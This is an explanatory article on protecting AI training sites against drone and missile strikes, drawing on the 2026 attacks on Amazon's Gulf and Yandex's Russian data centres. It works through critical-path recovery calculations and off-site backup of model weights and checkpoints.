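# Protecting only the critical parts of an AI project against physical attack

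## Protecting parts of an AI project instead of all of it

Selective hardening means physically protecting only the parts of a site whose loss would delay recovery most. For a company or government that trains AI models, the candidates are the weights (the learned numbers in a trained model), spare accelerators (the chips, such as GPUs, that train and run models), the large transformers that bring in grid power, and the central network switches. The rest of the site stays about as exposed as any warehouse. The owner accepts that an attack may stop the work, and spends money to make the stoppage shorter.

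Until 2026 few owners had a practical reason to weigh that bargain, because nobody had bombed a commercial data centre. Several armies now have.

### The parts of a training site

A data centre looks like a plain industrial shed from the outside. It contains one or more compute halls, the rooms or buildings where the accelerators sit in tall cabinets called racks. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, say a rack of AI chips needs over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. Training can use clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, and they expect a single training run to need up to a gigawatt soon, enough to power a city.

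Storage takes up far less floor space. It holds the training data, code, weights and checkpoints, which are saved states that let engineers resume a training run after a failure.

Training splits one calculation across thousands of accelerators. Each computes its share, then exchanges results with the others over a network before the next step begins. Small switches connect neighbouring racks, and core switches, the top tier, connect the groups of accelerators into one cluster. If the core switches fail, each group may still run, but the site can no longer train one large model on all the groups at once.

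Electricity usually arrives from the grid at high voltage. Large power transformers in the site's substation step the voltage down, and smaller equipment then distributes the power to the halls. Batteries, known as uninterruptible power supplies, provide power in a blackout until backup generators start. Some of the newest campuses are due to have their own power stations.

Nearly all of that power ends up as heat. Pumps and pipes carry it out of the halls to chillers, fans or cooling towers, which release it into the air. According to Vogt and Kollars, some of the larger data centres use up to 5 million gallons of water a day.

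Much of the power and cooling equipment, including transformers, generators, chillers, fans and any gas turbines, usually stands outdoors because it needs air, gives off heat or exhaust, or poses a fire risk next to the racks. Accelerators, storage, switches and most batteries sit indoors, under a roof designed for weather. Futurism's *Iran Is Bombing Data Centers in Retaliation* names turbines and air-conditioning units among the exposed features that make such sites hard to fortify. Even if the servers are untouched, damage to power distribution or cooling is enough to disable the site, as Mint's *Decoded* points out, and replacement parts may be slow to arrive. Protecting only the halls therefore leaves a good part of the problem unaddressed.

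### Why armies now aim at data centres

Data center owners have long guarded against burglars, spies and power cuts, but guards, cameras, fences and spare generators do little against explosives delivered by air. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* quotes Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the power company Constellation, wondering who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone can take out.

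Vogt and Kollars explain that data centres attract attackers because they are large, immobile and expensive, and depend on local power, water and data lines. One strike also hurts every organisation that relies on the site. Rebuilding is slow and expensive. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites an average of about $11.7 million per megawatt to develop a data centre in the United States. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would cost roughly $1.2 billion. The Forum says recovery is slow because it has to wait for construction, scarce components, and engineers to bring complicated power and cooling systems back into service.

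Military use gives attackers another motive. Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia, in RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, note that the same commercial cloud may carry banking and military work, and that an outside army cannot reliably tell which buildings handle which. They doubt that Iran knew whether the sites it struck in the Gulf served American or Israeli forces. They think the strikes served mostly to send a message and impose costs on Gulf states and American companies.

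Those strikes began on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the region by August. Amazon's sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

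Amazon's Gulf sites mostly sold general cloud services, so they are an imperfect guide to what would happen to an AI developer's training cluster. A closer case came in October, when Ukrainian drones hit three data centres run by the Russian internet company Yandex. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, writes that the buildings housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. He expects the loss to set back Russian AI work but have little effect on the global AI race. OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, predicts that all sides will target data centres from now on, including in conflicts short of war.

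AI itself could also be the reason for an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. The measures they describe escalate from spying, through covert tampering and open cyberattacks, to strikes on data centres or the power plants that feed them, though they think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Whether such threats would restrain anyone is debatable, but if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, the owner of a leading AI project has to treat a capable state as a possible attacker, even in peacetime.

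### Three classes of attack, and the insider

How much a wall or a spare part helps depends on what hits the site. Three classes of attack are enough for planning, grouped by what reaches the equipment rather than what launched it.

*Drones and fragments.* A small warhead hits one point, or debris from an explosion or interception scatters over the site. The blast is limited, but fire and the water used to fight it can spread the damage. Outdoor equipment and thin roofs are at risk, and screens and modest walls can considerably reduce the damage. The attacks of 1 March caused both kinds of damage in one morning.

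An attack may consist of only one or several large missile warheads hitting the site, as in Iran's attack on an Amazon site in Bahrain in July 2026. An ordinary data hall offers almost no resistance, so anything near the point of impact is lost, but equipment elsewhere on a large campus may survive.

*Sustained or deeply penetrating strikes.* The attacker returns, perhaps repeatedly and perhaps just after repairs, or uses weapons that pass through earth and concrete before exploding. A shelter that survives one hit may not survive several. This class is hard to separate from the previous one because, after two attacks, a defender cannot know whether a third will follow. Iran's July attack, for example, came months after the first damage to Amazon's Bahrain operations.

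Private owners have little power to stop a weapon in flight, though that would be better than absorbing the hit. The Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) warns that aviation law severely limits how operators may respond to drones. Stokel-Walker, in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (the Ukrainian version of a *Scientific American* article), adds that jamming a drone or shooting it down generally takes official permission, and that some newer drones have no control signal to jam. Air defence is mostly a job for governments, but owners can decide what to shelter, what to keep in reserve and where to put it.

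Physical barriers don't stop sabotage by insiders, such as a technician with a valid badge. Hendrycks and colleagues mention insiders, whether well placed or under extortion, who could tamper with weights or training data. Hardening can even make sabotage slightly easier if the owner puts everything irreplaceable in one room that one person can open. The remedies are vetting, access rules, and copies that no single employee controls. Some operators have started to tighten vetting. AFCOM, a trade association for data-centre staff, reported an industry survey in which 84% of respondents had changed their physical security requirements within the past 12 to 24 months. Stricter vetting of vendors and contractors was among the most common changes.

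### The four choices

The first option is to use only ordinary security and rely on insurance, rebuilding and distance from any war. This may be entirely sensible for a site far from any conflict. But insurance is less dependable than it was. Goldman quotes a broker at Marsh who says some insurers are uncomfortable with certain risks, and reports that premiums are rising sharply.

The second approach is selective hardening. In its smallest form, operators can build protective screens around vulnerable equipment such as generators and ventilation units, as Peter Judge, an Uptime Institute analyst quoted by Stokel-Walker, advises. A fuller version would add a weight vault (a protected store for weights, checkpoints and the records engineers need to use them), a sheltered stock of accelerators, and spare transformers and core switches.

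Protecting only the critical parts of a site can work because many repairs can happen at the same time. Suppose a strike wrecks a hall and the site's transformers, and that rebuilding the hall takes 12 months while new transformers take 30 months to arrive (illustrative figures). Builders can work on the hall while the factory makes the transformers, so the site comes back after 30 months, not 42. If the owner had kept spare transformers under shelter, the site would come back after 12 months, 18 months sooner. If the owner had sheltered the hall instead and left the transformers exposed, the wait would still be 30 months, so the choice of parts to protect matters more than the amount of protection.

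Hardened halls, the third option, enclose the whole compute hall, with its power and cooling, in a structure strong enough to keep working through an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the extreme version, a data centre deep underground, and judge it nearly impractical. They say construction can take three to five times as long as usual, so a site that would normally take two years would take six to ten. They also expect total spending of several hundred billion dollars, awkward cooling, and great difficulty in adding chips later. The estimate is rough, and it comes from writers who would like states to agree not to build such fortresses. Others without that stake are also doubtful. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told Goldman that not much can be done to harden these buildings against bombs and drones, and Oleksandr Olshansky, president of the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost,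 told Stokel-Walker that putting a data centre deep underground is hardly realistic. Neither man was talking about protecting a few selected items, which is a much smaller job.

The fourth is dispersal, which means spreading equipment or copies over several distant sites. A Russian attack destroyed MiroHost's data centre in Kyiv on 23 September 2026, but only about one customer in twenty suffered, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Olshansky says this required roughly doubling the company's available capacity. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, want governments to prioritise geographic dispersion. The distance between sites also matters. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that the March strikes defeated standard cloud backup arrangements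 because they damaged several sites at the same time.

MiroHost's approach only partly suits an AI developer. A web host can move its customers to rented servers abroad. An AI developer can send a copy of its weights abroad just as cheaply, but a second training cluster costs about as much as the first, and splitting one training run between distant sites is harder than spreading a thousand small websites across them. Dispersal may therefore suit the weights well but the accelerators poorly, and a planner can combine it with selective hardening, choosing for each part.

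The two approaches also have different aims. Hardened halls are for an owner who cannot tolerate an interruption. Training continues if the structure holds, but if it fails, the owner may be no better placed to rebuild than one who spent nothing on protection. Selective hardening is planned on the assumption that an attack will interrupt training, and its success is measured by recovery time, the time from an attack until a stated share of computing capacity works again. An owner who needs half the cluster back within three months may protect different things from one who needs all of it within a year.

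Protecting only the critical parts of an AI project could prevent most of the delay caused by a drone strike on the cooling yard. If a missile destroys a hall full of accelerators, the time saved depends on how many chips the owner kept elsewhere. Partial protection may save very little time against an attacker who returns after every repair.

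## Finding the parts that decide how long recovery takes

Before looking at any equipment, a planner has to decide how much of the site must work again, and how soon. Yandex had to decide this in a hurry after the October strikes. Its engineers restored payments and transfers first, and credit products and transaction histories later, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Its taxi business has since prepared three operating modes for different amounts of available computing. The mode that uses the least computing prioritizes finding a driver and passing on the order.

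Once an AI developer has set a recovery target, the planner lists what an attack could destroy, down to cable sets, pump controllers and engineering drawings. For each item, the planner asks how long it takes to replace, how much stops without it, how small it is, how much it would cost to shelter, and whether a copy elsewhere would work as well as sheltering it.

### Four tests for each part

Most items, such as doors, lights and ordinary cable, come off the list because a builder can get them within weeks. For the rest, the planner should estimate the wait for an order placed after the attack. It may be much longer than usual, because neighbours may want the same equipment and fighting may close the normal route. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026), a Czech account of the Gulf strikes, explains that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical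 and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to move. RFE/RL's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы* (2026) put Yandex's wait for replacement equipment at up to half a year.

The planner then estimates what share of the computing stops while the part is missing. Losing one rack in a thousand stops a thousandth of the computing, and losing the only transformer stops all of it. If a site has four cooling pumps and needs three, losing one stops nothing, but a single warhead can wreck all four if they stand side by side. So the planner has to consider groups of neighbouring parts as well as single ones. The same problem exists at a larger scale. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that Amazon can lose one data centre with little trouble, but if it loses several in one zone there may not be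 enough machines left to do the work.

The cost of sheltering a part depends heavily on whether it has to run. A spare in a crate needs a dry room with strong walls and a way to get it out again. A working part also needs power, cooling and regular visits from staff, each of which requires another opening in the walls. Cost also depends on size, since a set of model weights fits on a shelf of drives while a large cluster fills a hall.

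Data usually does well on the last test, because copies cost little and can be moved quickly. After the March strikes, Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, moved its systems to another Amazon region overnight and announced full service the next day, according to Centrum.cz. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex's cloud business could not recover 2.84% of its customers' data, but that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. The 2.84% figure is Yandex's own, and the company partly blamed customers for not making backups.

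Machinery is more expensive to duplicate, but an ordinary warehouse several hundred kilometres away may protect a spare transformer or switch as well as a bunker beside the original would. The extra day or two on a lorry hardly matters in a repair that takes months. The owner does need to know that the roads and borders in between will stay open, and that the spare still fits the site, which may have changed since the purchase.

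### The longest repair chain

A part can do badly on all these tests and still not be worth sheltering, because repairs overlap. To see which parts matter, the planner lists four steps in order for each destroyed part.

- *Clearing* means making the place safe: removing debris and unexploded weapons, pumping out water, and getting permission to switch the power back on.
- *Obtaining* means getting a replacement to the site. For a part the owner has to order, this is the lead time.
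- *Installing* means putting the part in place and connecting it.
- *Testing* means checking that it works, alone and with everything around it.

Within a chain, the steps follow one another, so their durations add up. The site recovers when the longest chain ends, and project managers call that chain the critical path. In symbols, if part *i* needs *c* days of clearing, *o* of obtaining, *n* of installing and *t* of testing, then

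chain time of *i* = *c* + *o* + *n* + *t*

recovery time = the largest chain time among all the destroyed parts

Sheltering a spare replaces the lead time *o* with the time it takes to fetch the spare from its store. The time needed for clearing, installing and testing stays the same.

In this example, which uses invented parts and numbers, a site loses parts A, B and C in one attack. Without A, the site's computing falls by a fifth, perhaps because A feeds one of five halls. If either B or C is missing, nothing runs. Fetching a sheltered spare takes 5 days.

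| Days | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Obtaining a new part | 300 | 180 | 60 |
| Installing | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Testing | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Chain time, nothing sheltered | 360 | 240 | 150 |
| Chain time with a sheltered spare | 65 | 65 | 95 |

With nothing sheltered, the site takes 360 days to return to full capacity, because A's chain takes that long. Sheltering a spare for A shortens that chain by 295 days, but the site returns to full capacity only 120 days sooner, because B still takes 240. Sheltering only B would save no time, because A would still take 360 days. With A and B both sheltered, the site takes 150 days, because C takes that long. With all three sheltered, it takes 95 days, and more spares would not help, because the remaining time is spent clearing, installing and testing.

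Sheltering a single part can therefore shorten recovery by at most the gap between the longest chain and the next longest. A planner who ranks parts by lead time alone will overrate part A, and one who shelters a part lower on the list may spend the money without shortening recovery at all.

The critical path also depends on the owner's recovery goal. If the owner needs only 80% of capacity, the site can reach that without A, so the critical path runs through B. Recovery to 80% takes 240 days with nothing sheltered and 150 days with only B sheltered.

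### Counting lost compute-days

Recovery time is the same for a site that runs at 80% capacity for months while it waits for one last part and a site that is offline for that whole period. Counting lost compute-days captures the difference. One compute-day is the whole site running for one day, and the loss is the sum of the shares of capacity missing on each day until recovery. A site that is offline for 10 days and then runs at half capacity for 20 days loses 10 + (0.5 × 20) = 20 compute-days.

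If nothing is sheltered in the invented example, the site is offline for 240 days and then runs at 80% capacity for another 120, until A arrives. The loss is 240 + (0.2 × 120) = 264 compute-days. The same calculation for each choice gives these illustrative figures:

| Sheltered spares | Days to 80% | Days to 100% | Lost compute-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 360 | 264 |
| A | 240 | 240 | 240 |
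| B | 150 | 360 | 192 |
| C | 240 | 360 | 264 |
| A and B | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| B and C | 95 | 360 | 148 |
| A, B and C | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Sheltering A cuts the time to full recovery by a third but saves only 24 compute-days, while sheltering B saves 72 without shortening full recovery. An owner would lose almost the same amount of computing by sheltering A and B as by sheltering B and C. An owner who needs the complete cluster for one big training run would choose A and B, while an owner who mostly serves customers would choose B and C.

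Prices can help decide which parts to protect. If shelter and spare together cost $12 million for A, $6 million for B and $2 million for C, protecting B and C costs $8 million and saves 116 compute-days, at about $69,000 per compute-day. Protecting A and B costs $18 million and saves 114, at about $158,000 each. Adding A to B and C saves 53 more compute-days for another $12 million, or about $226,000 each. These costs per compute-day assume that the attack happens. If the owner puts the chance of attack at one in ten over the life of the shelter, the cost per expected compute-day saved is ten times as high.

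The measure has weaknesses. It gives every day equal weight, though a developer racing a rival may care most about the first weeks. It also relies on 80% of the machines doing 80% of the work. That is roughly true when the machines serve many separate customers, but less reliable for a single training run, where the surviving machines have to work together.

The chains also simplify real repairs, where crews and cranes are limited. Sheltering spares makes the shortage worse because all the installation then falls in the same few weeks. With all three spares in store, the example assumes that three crews start on day 25. If a single crew installs C, then B, then A, the last part finishes testing on day 145 (25 + 50 + 30 + 30 + 10) instead of day 95. An owner who pays for sheltered spares may also need a standing contract with installers.

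Durations are guesses, and this uncertainty raises the expected recovery time. Suppose two chains each have an even chance of taking 200 or 300 days, and the delays are unrelated. Each chain averages 250 days, but the site recovers in 200 days only if both chains take 200, which happens one time in four. Recovery therefore averages (0.25 × 200) + (0.75 × 300) = 275 days. This is why it makes sense to shelter parts on chains that are nearly as long as the critical path, since a small delay could make any of them the longest.

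Finally, the list of destroyed parts depends on the attack. Fragments landing in the cooling yard and a missile hitting the compute hall lead to different chains of repairs. A planner can repeat the calculation for each class of attack and spend first on protecting parts that are on or near the critical path in more than one.

### The Amazon sites in the Gulf

Amazon's attempt to recover from such an attack is the best documented. Amazon Web Services divides its business into regions, and each region into at least three availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centres. Chan explains that the zones are some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of each other. If one zone fails, a customer with copies in another can carry on. This design works well against fires and power cuts, which rarely affect two zones at once.

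The strikes of 1 March damaged two buildings in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Stack notes that Amazon referred only to "objects" striking its infrastructure and did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble. It then described structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires.

The first delay was in clearing the site. In early March the operator was still waiting for permission to switch the power back on safely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). Engineers could not find out whether the structure was standing and the servers were intact until someone declared the site safe.

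Some detail on equipment comes from an internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained and Centrum.cz summarises. In the worst-hit Emirati building, 14 racks of rented servers were out of service and the attack affected five more. Water had got in and the cooling had failed. A second building had an indirect hit and a small fire, which does not quite fit Amazon's public account of two direct strikes, and a third had local network trouble. Nineteen racks is a small number for a commercial data centre, so if the count was complete, broken servers were a minor part of the damage. The longer chains of repair work probably involved the building, its power and its cooling.

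Amazon kept lengthening its estimate of how long recovery would take. On Monday 2 March it said restoring power and connections would take "at least a day", and then it stopped giving times, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. By the next morning it expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports. At the end of April, two months after the strikes, it told customers that normal service in the Emirates was still several months away, and it had stopped charging them during repairs, according to heise's *After drone attack*. Some customers' systems in the region were still running normally.

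Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March, and another fire was reported at a site linked to Amazon on 1 April, according to Centrum.cz. That month Amazon lost a second availability zone, and the whole Bahrain region went offline. Amazon had started urging customers to move elsewhere after the first zone failed, and most did so in time, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Missiles hit one of the Bahrain sites again in July.

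Recovery time mattered in Bahrain because spare zones cover for a damaged one only while they survive. A longer repair allows more time for another hit to bring everything down, a risk that critical-path calculations leave out. Amazon's first Bahrain zone had been having problems for at least a month when the second failed. If engineers had restored the first within two or three weeks, the region might have stayed online through April, though further strikes could have hit either zone again.

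On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, Amazon published two notices, which Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* compares. In Bahrain, Amazon could not restore any data or systems that customers had kept only in that region. In the Emirates, the permanent loss covered one zone of three, and work continued on the other two. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services could withstand, and that it had tried every option for recovering what customers had not moved.

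In September, Amazon was replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised news in the coming months. It promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. It gave no date for reopening either region, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. On 26 October, nearly eight months after the strikes, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still cited the September notices as Amazon's latest update.

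Amazon made its first recovery estimate before engineers had been through the buildings, and it was wrong by a factor of at least two hundred. A planner who builds an AI project's chain of recovery steps from a supplier's quoted dates and a contractor's best guess is likely to underestimate how long recovery will take.

Eight months is still a poor estimate of how long a bombed training cluster would take to rebuild. Amazon's sites ran thousands of unrelated jobs, and some carried on while others failed, but the same damage could stop a whole training run. A training cluster might also recover faster in some ways, because its owner has a single customer and can decide alone what to restore first, whereas Amazon had to restore storage, databases and dozens of other services for everybody.

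Repairs also had to stop for new strikes, and the continuing war made shipping difficult. Once most customers had moved away, Amazon also had little to gain from rushing expensive equipment into a place where it might soon lose it again. Some of the delay may therefore have been a choice, and an AI developer with billions of dollars of idle chips, or a government behind it, might choose to rebuild faster.

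The most serious limit of this case is that Amazon has published little about individual components. According to The Stack, the company declined to answer questions or give information beyond its status page. Nobody outside Amazon can say how long it waited for electrical equipment, or whether the building, the power or the cooling delayed the rest. The case shows that recovery from an attack by a few drones can take more than half a year, but not which part a planner should shelter.

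### Yandex moved instead of waiting

Yandex's recovery in Russia was much quicker by one measure. Between 8 and 11 October drones hit three of its data centres, with power capacities of about 12, 63 and 40 megawatts according to Tatar-inform's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак БПЛА*. The 12- and 40-megawatt sites stopped completely, and the 63-megawatt site lost part of its capacity. As an illustration, using power as a rough stand-in for computing, the two stopped sites made up 45% of the three-site total (52 of 115 megawatts). For each week they stayed offline, the three sites together lost about 3.2 days of their full computing output (7 × 0.45), before counting the damage at the third site.

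Yet Yandex's main cloud services were back by 23 October, 15 days after the first strike, and the company declared normal operation from 19 November, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). It recovered largely by moving out of the damaged buildings. Russia's digital ministry helped it find other premises, according to RB.ru's *Минцифры помогло Яндексу найти новые площадки после пожаров в ЦОД* (2026). Engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that Konstantin Kramlikh of Yandex Cloud said normally takes months, Vedomosti reports.

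Yandex shortened its critical path by fitting out another hall instead of repairing the damaged one. That option depended on suitable buildings being available and on a government willing to help find them. A cloud service can also restart in pieces, on whatever machines are available. The company has not said how much of its lost capacity the new sites replaced, so a return to normal service does not mean that it recovered all its computing.

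Yandex's three AI supercomputers are the closest thing to a training cluster in either case, and the evidence on them conflicts. On the day of the first strike, which hit the site housing two of them, Yandex could not say whether it could restore the equipment there, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026). A week later, specialists cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought fire and smoke had probably badly damaged all three machines. The sites cool their servers with outside air, which can carry soot onto the circuit boards and short them. The specialists expected cleaning to take months and replacing damaged chips to take years.

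Then, on 26 October, Yandex announced that all three machines had survived and that it had moved them to safer places, as The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports. Neither account is conclusive, because Yandex has an incentive to deny damage and the specialists were partly reasoning from the cooling design. If Yandex is right, Connor Martin's forecast of a setback for Russian AI assumed a loss of chips that did not happen.

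Even then, the machines were still offline more than two weeks after the last of the three strikes. Surviving accelerators need a hall with enough power, cooling and network connections to work. If an owner's chips survive an attack, its recovery time may depend on how quickly it can get a suitable building, which it may not have thought to reserve.

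## Keeping the weights, code and training records

A rebuilt or relocated cluster can do nothing useful until engineers load the files the old one was working on. Copying those files costs far less than duplicating any machine, and no supplier sells replacements, so owners who harden only part of a project usually protect the files first. The files also need protection from thieves, who can take a copy and leave the original in place.

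### What has to survive

The final weights are enough to run a finished model, but resuming an interrupted training run requires more data. Most developers train with a method such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter (learned number), one of the recent corrections to it and one of their squares. These averages, called the optimizer state, determine the size of the next correction. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains that they take up most of a checkpoint and that engineers cannot restart training properly without them.

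If a weight and its two averages each take 4 bytes, a checkpoint needs 12 bytes per parameter, and *FFTrainer* (2025) gives the same figure for Adam. A model with a trillion parameters therefore has a 12-terabyte checkpoint, while its finished weights alone take 2 terabytes at 2 bytes each.

The other files can be large. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that Inclusion AI trained Ling-1T, its trillion-parameter model, on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. The vocabulary of about 156,000 tokens is too large for 2-byte numbers, so at 4 bytes per token the text would fill about 80 terabytes (an illustrative figure). The raw data was much larger. For program code alone, Inclusion AI collected 2.7 trillion tokens and selected a top-quality 600 billion. A developer who kept the raw files but lost the selection would have to filter and rewrite everything again, so the processed data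 deserves protection before the raw data.

The same team ran about a thousand small experiments to choose settings for the large model. The results might fit on a laptop, but repeating the experiments would take a great deal of cluster time. Experiment records also show why engineers rejected an approach, which the final code usually does not.

Reinforcement-learning environments are the simulated tasks a model practises on and the software that scores its attempts. They often depend on outside services and particular software versions, so an owner has to save those too. The cluster configuration records which switch each machine connects to and which drivers it runs. It is tiny, but without it engineers have to work out the old setup by trial and error.

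A 100 Gbit/s link carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so sending a 12-terabyte checkpoint takes 960 seconds (12,000 ÷ 12.5), or 16 minutes. Sending five petabytes takes 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days. The sizes below are illustrative.

| Files | Assumed size | Time at 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 2 TB | 2.7 minutes |
| One full checkpoint | 12 TB | 16 minutes |
| Code, configuration and experiment records | 10 TB | 13 minutes |
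| Reinforcement-learning environments | 50 TB | 67 minutes |
| Processed training text | 80 TB | 1.8 hours |
| Raw data, including images and video | 5 PB | 4.6 days |

Links rarely run at full speed. At 70% of full speed, sending the checkpoint takes 23 minutes and sending the raw data takes 6.6 days. Everything except the raw data could still leave the site in about five hours, and the owner has to send the raw data only once, and then only additions to it. The encryption keys take up a few kilobytes and should be sent separately from everything else.

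### How often to copy

Large clusters break down so often that developers already save checkpoints every hour or so. Saving more often slows the training, and saving less often means redoing more work after a failure. Suppose each save costs δ hours of training and failures come every M hours on average. Saving every T hours then wastes a share δ/T of the time on saving and a share T/2M on redone work, because a failure falls on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives

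T = √(2δM)

Engineers call this the Young/Daly formula. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a team training on 504 GPUs measured an average of 56.2 hours between failures. The team lost an average of 0.98 hours of training in each of 23 abnormal stops, but lost two to three hours when an unexpected failure came late in the interval between saves. In two training phases, it saved only about a third as often as the formula recommends. Ling-1T's developers derived the same formula slightly differently and saved every 48 minutes.

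These intervals suit the failure of a chip or a server. The saves usually go to storage in or near the same hall, where a strike could destroy them along with the accelerators. Some newer methods depend even more on part of the cluster surviving. Developers often run several identical copies of the model side by side on different data, and FFTrainer's frequent light saves leave out the weights when another group of machines holds the same ones. This works when one machine fails, but if the hall burns down, the other copies of the weights are lost too. FFTrainer also makes a complete save less often, for example every 500 training steps, and that save is the one to store at another site.

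*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) matches each kind of failure, from a single GPU crash to a cluster-wide outage, with a different layer of storage. A remote vault could be one more layer. Saves took less than 10 seconds, but the largest model tested had 40 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of the size assumed here.

*LayerCheck* (2026) describes a way to reduce the traffic when developers are refining a model after its main training. Engineers save each layer separately, with its own optimizer state, and save the fast-changing layers more often. After a failure, they combine the newest version of each layer into one checkpoint. Because that checkpoint mixes layers saved at different times, an owner who relies on this method off site should first check that training resumes well from it, and should also keep an occasional complete checkpoint.

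The off-site copying schedule determines how much training a strike destroys. The average loss is half the copying interval plus the time a copy takes to arrive. In an illustrative 90-day training run, a strike would destroy about 46 minutes of work on average with hourly copies over the 100 Gbit/s link, about 12 hours with daily copies, and about three and a half days with weekly copies. With no off-site copy, a strike at a random moment would destroy 45 days of work on average. Daily copies therefore save about 44.5 days of training compared with no copies, and hourly copies save less than half a day more. If the site will take months to rebuild anyway, daily copying is probably enough.

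The formula supports the same conclusion. If an owner expects a strike every five years (43,800 hours) and each off-site copy delays training by a minute, the best interval is √(2 × 1/60 × 43,800), or about 38 hours. Lost work also takes longer to redo on a smaller cluster. If only half the accelerators are running, twelve lost hours of training take a full day to redo.

Owners also need to keep several older checkpoints, because a fault or a saboteur may damage the training weeks before anyone notices, and by then the newest checkpoint will contain the damage.

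### Bunker, distant site or offline store

A bunker beside the compute hall is easy to guard, and staff can move files into it quickly. But it is close to the attacker's target and has to survive every strike on the site. Even if the files survive, staff may not be able to reach them until someone clears the rubble and declares the area safe.

A copy at an ordinary data centre far away, outside the same conflict, avoids both problems. Amazon could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, but it helped those with backups start again in other regions, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

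FedRAMP's *Contingency Planning (CP)*, which lists controls for cloud services that American federal agencies use, calls for a backup site far enough from the main one to reduce exposure to the same threats. The controls come from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the official American guidance does not give a minimum distance. A site across town could be far enough to protect against a fire, but protecting against a state with long-range drones may require a site in another country. The owner should also ask whether that country could become a party to the same war.

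Distance does little against hackers, as FedRAMP notes for backup processing sites. Someone with a stolen administrator's password can delete an online copy a thousand kilometres away as easily as one next door. Hackers cannot reach offline copies on drives or tapes in a locked store, but these copies are slower to update and retrieve, and the owner has to keep equipment that can still read them.

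A rough calculation suggests that storing copies at distant sites can protect them better than an on-site bunker, if the owner chooses the places well. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of destroying a copy in the bunker, and each of two ordinary distant sites has a 10% chance of being lost in the same war. If the two sites' risks are unrelated, the chance of losing both distant copies is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Adding a 5% chance that one campaign hits both sites raises this to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01), or about 6%. A third copy in the same area would only lower it to about 5%, but moving one of the two copies far enough away to cut the shared risk to 0.5% would lower it to about 1.5%. These probabilities are invented, but the shared risk is likely to matter most for any plausible set.

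Storage itself is cheap. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, keeping ten checkpoints (120 terabytes) at another site would cost $2,400 a month, and keeping five petabytes of raw data there would cost $100,000 a month. An owner who can download or buy most of the raw data again might leave part of it out of the copy.

Keeping a copy at a distant site protects data from destruction at least as well as a bunker does, and ordinary storage probably costs less. The saving is less certain for valuable weights, because the distant site also has to keep out spies.

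### Every copy is another copy to steal

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights defines five security levels for AI developers. Level 1 covers amateur attackers. Level 5 describes a system that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could achieve Level 5 at the time.

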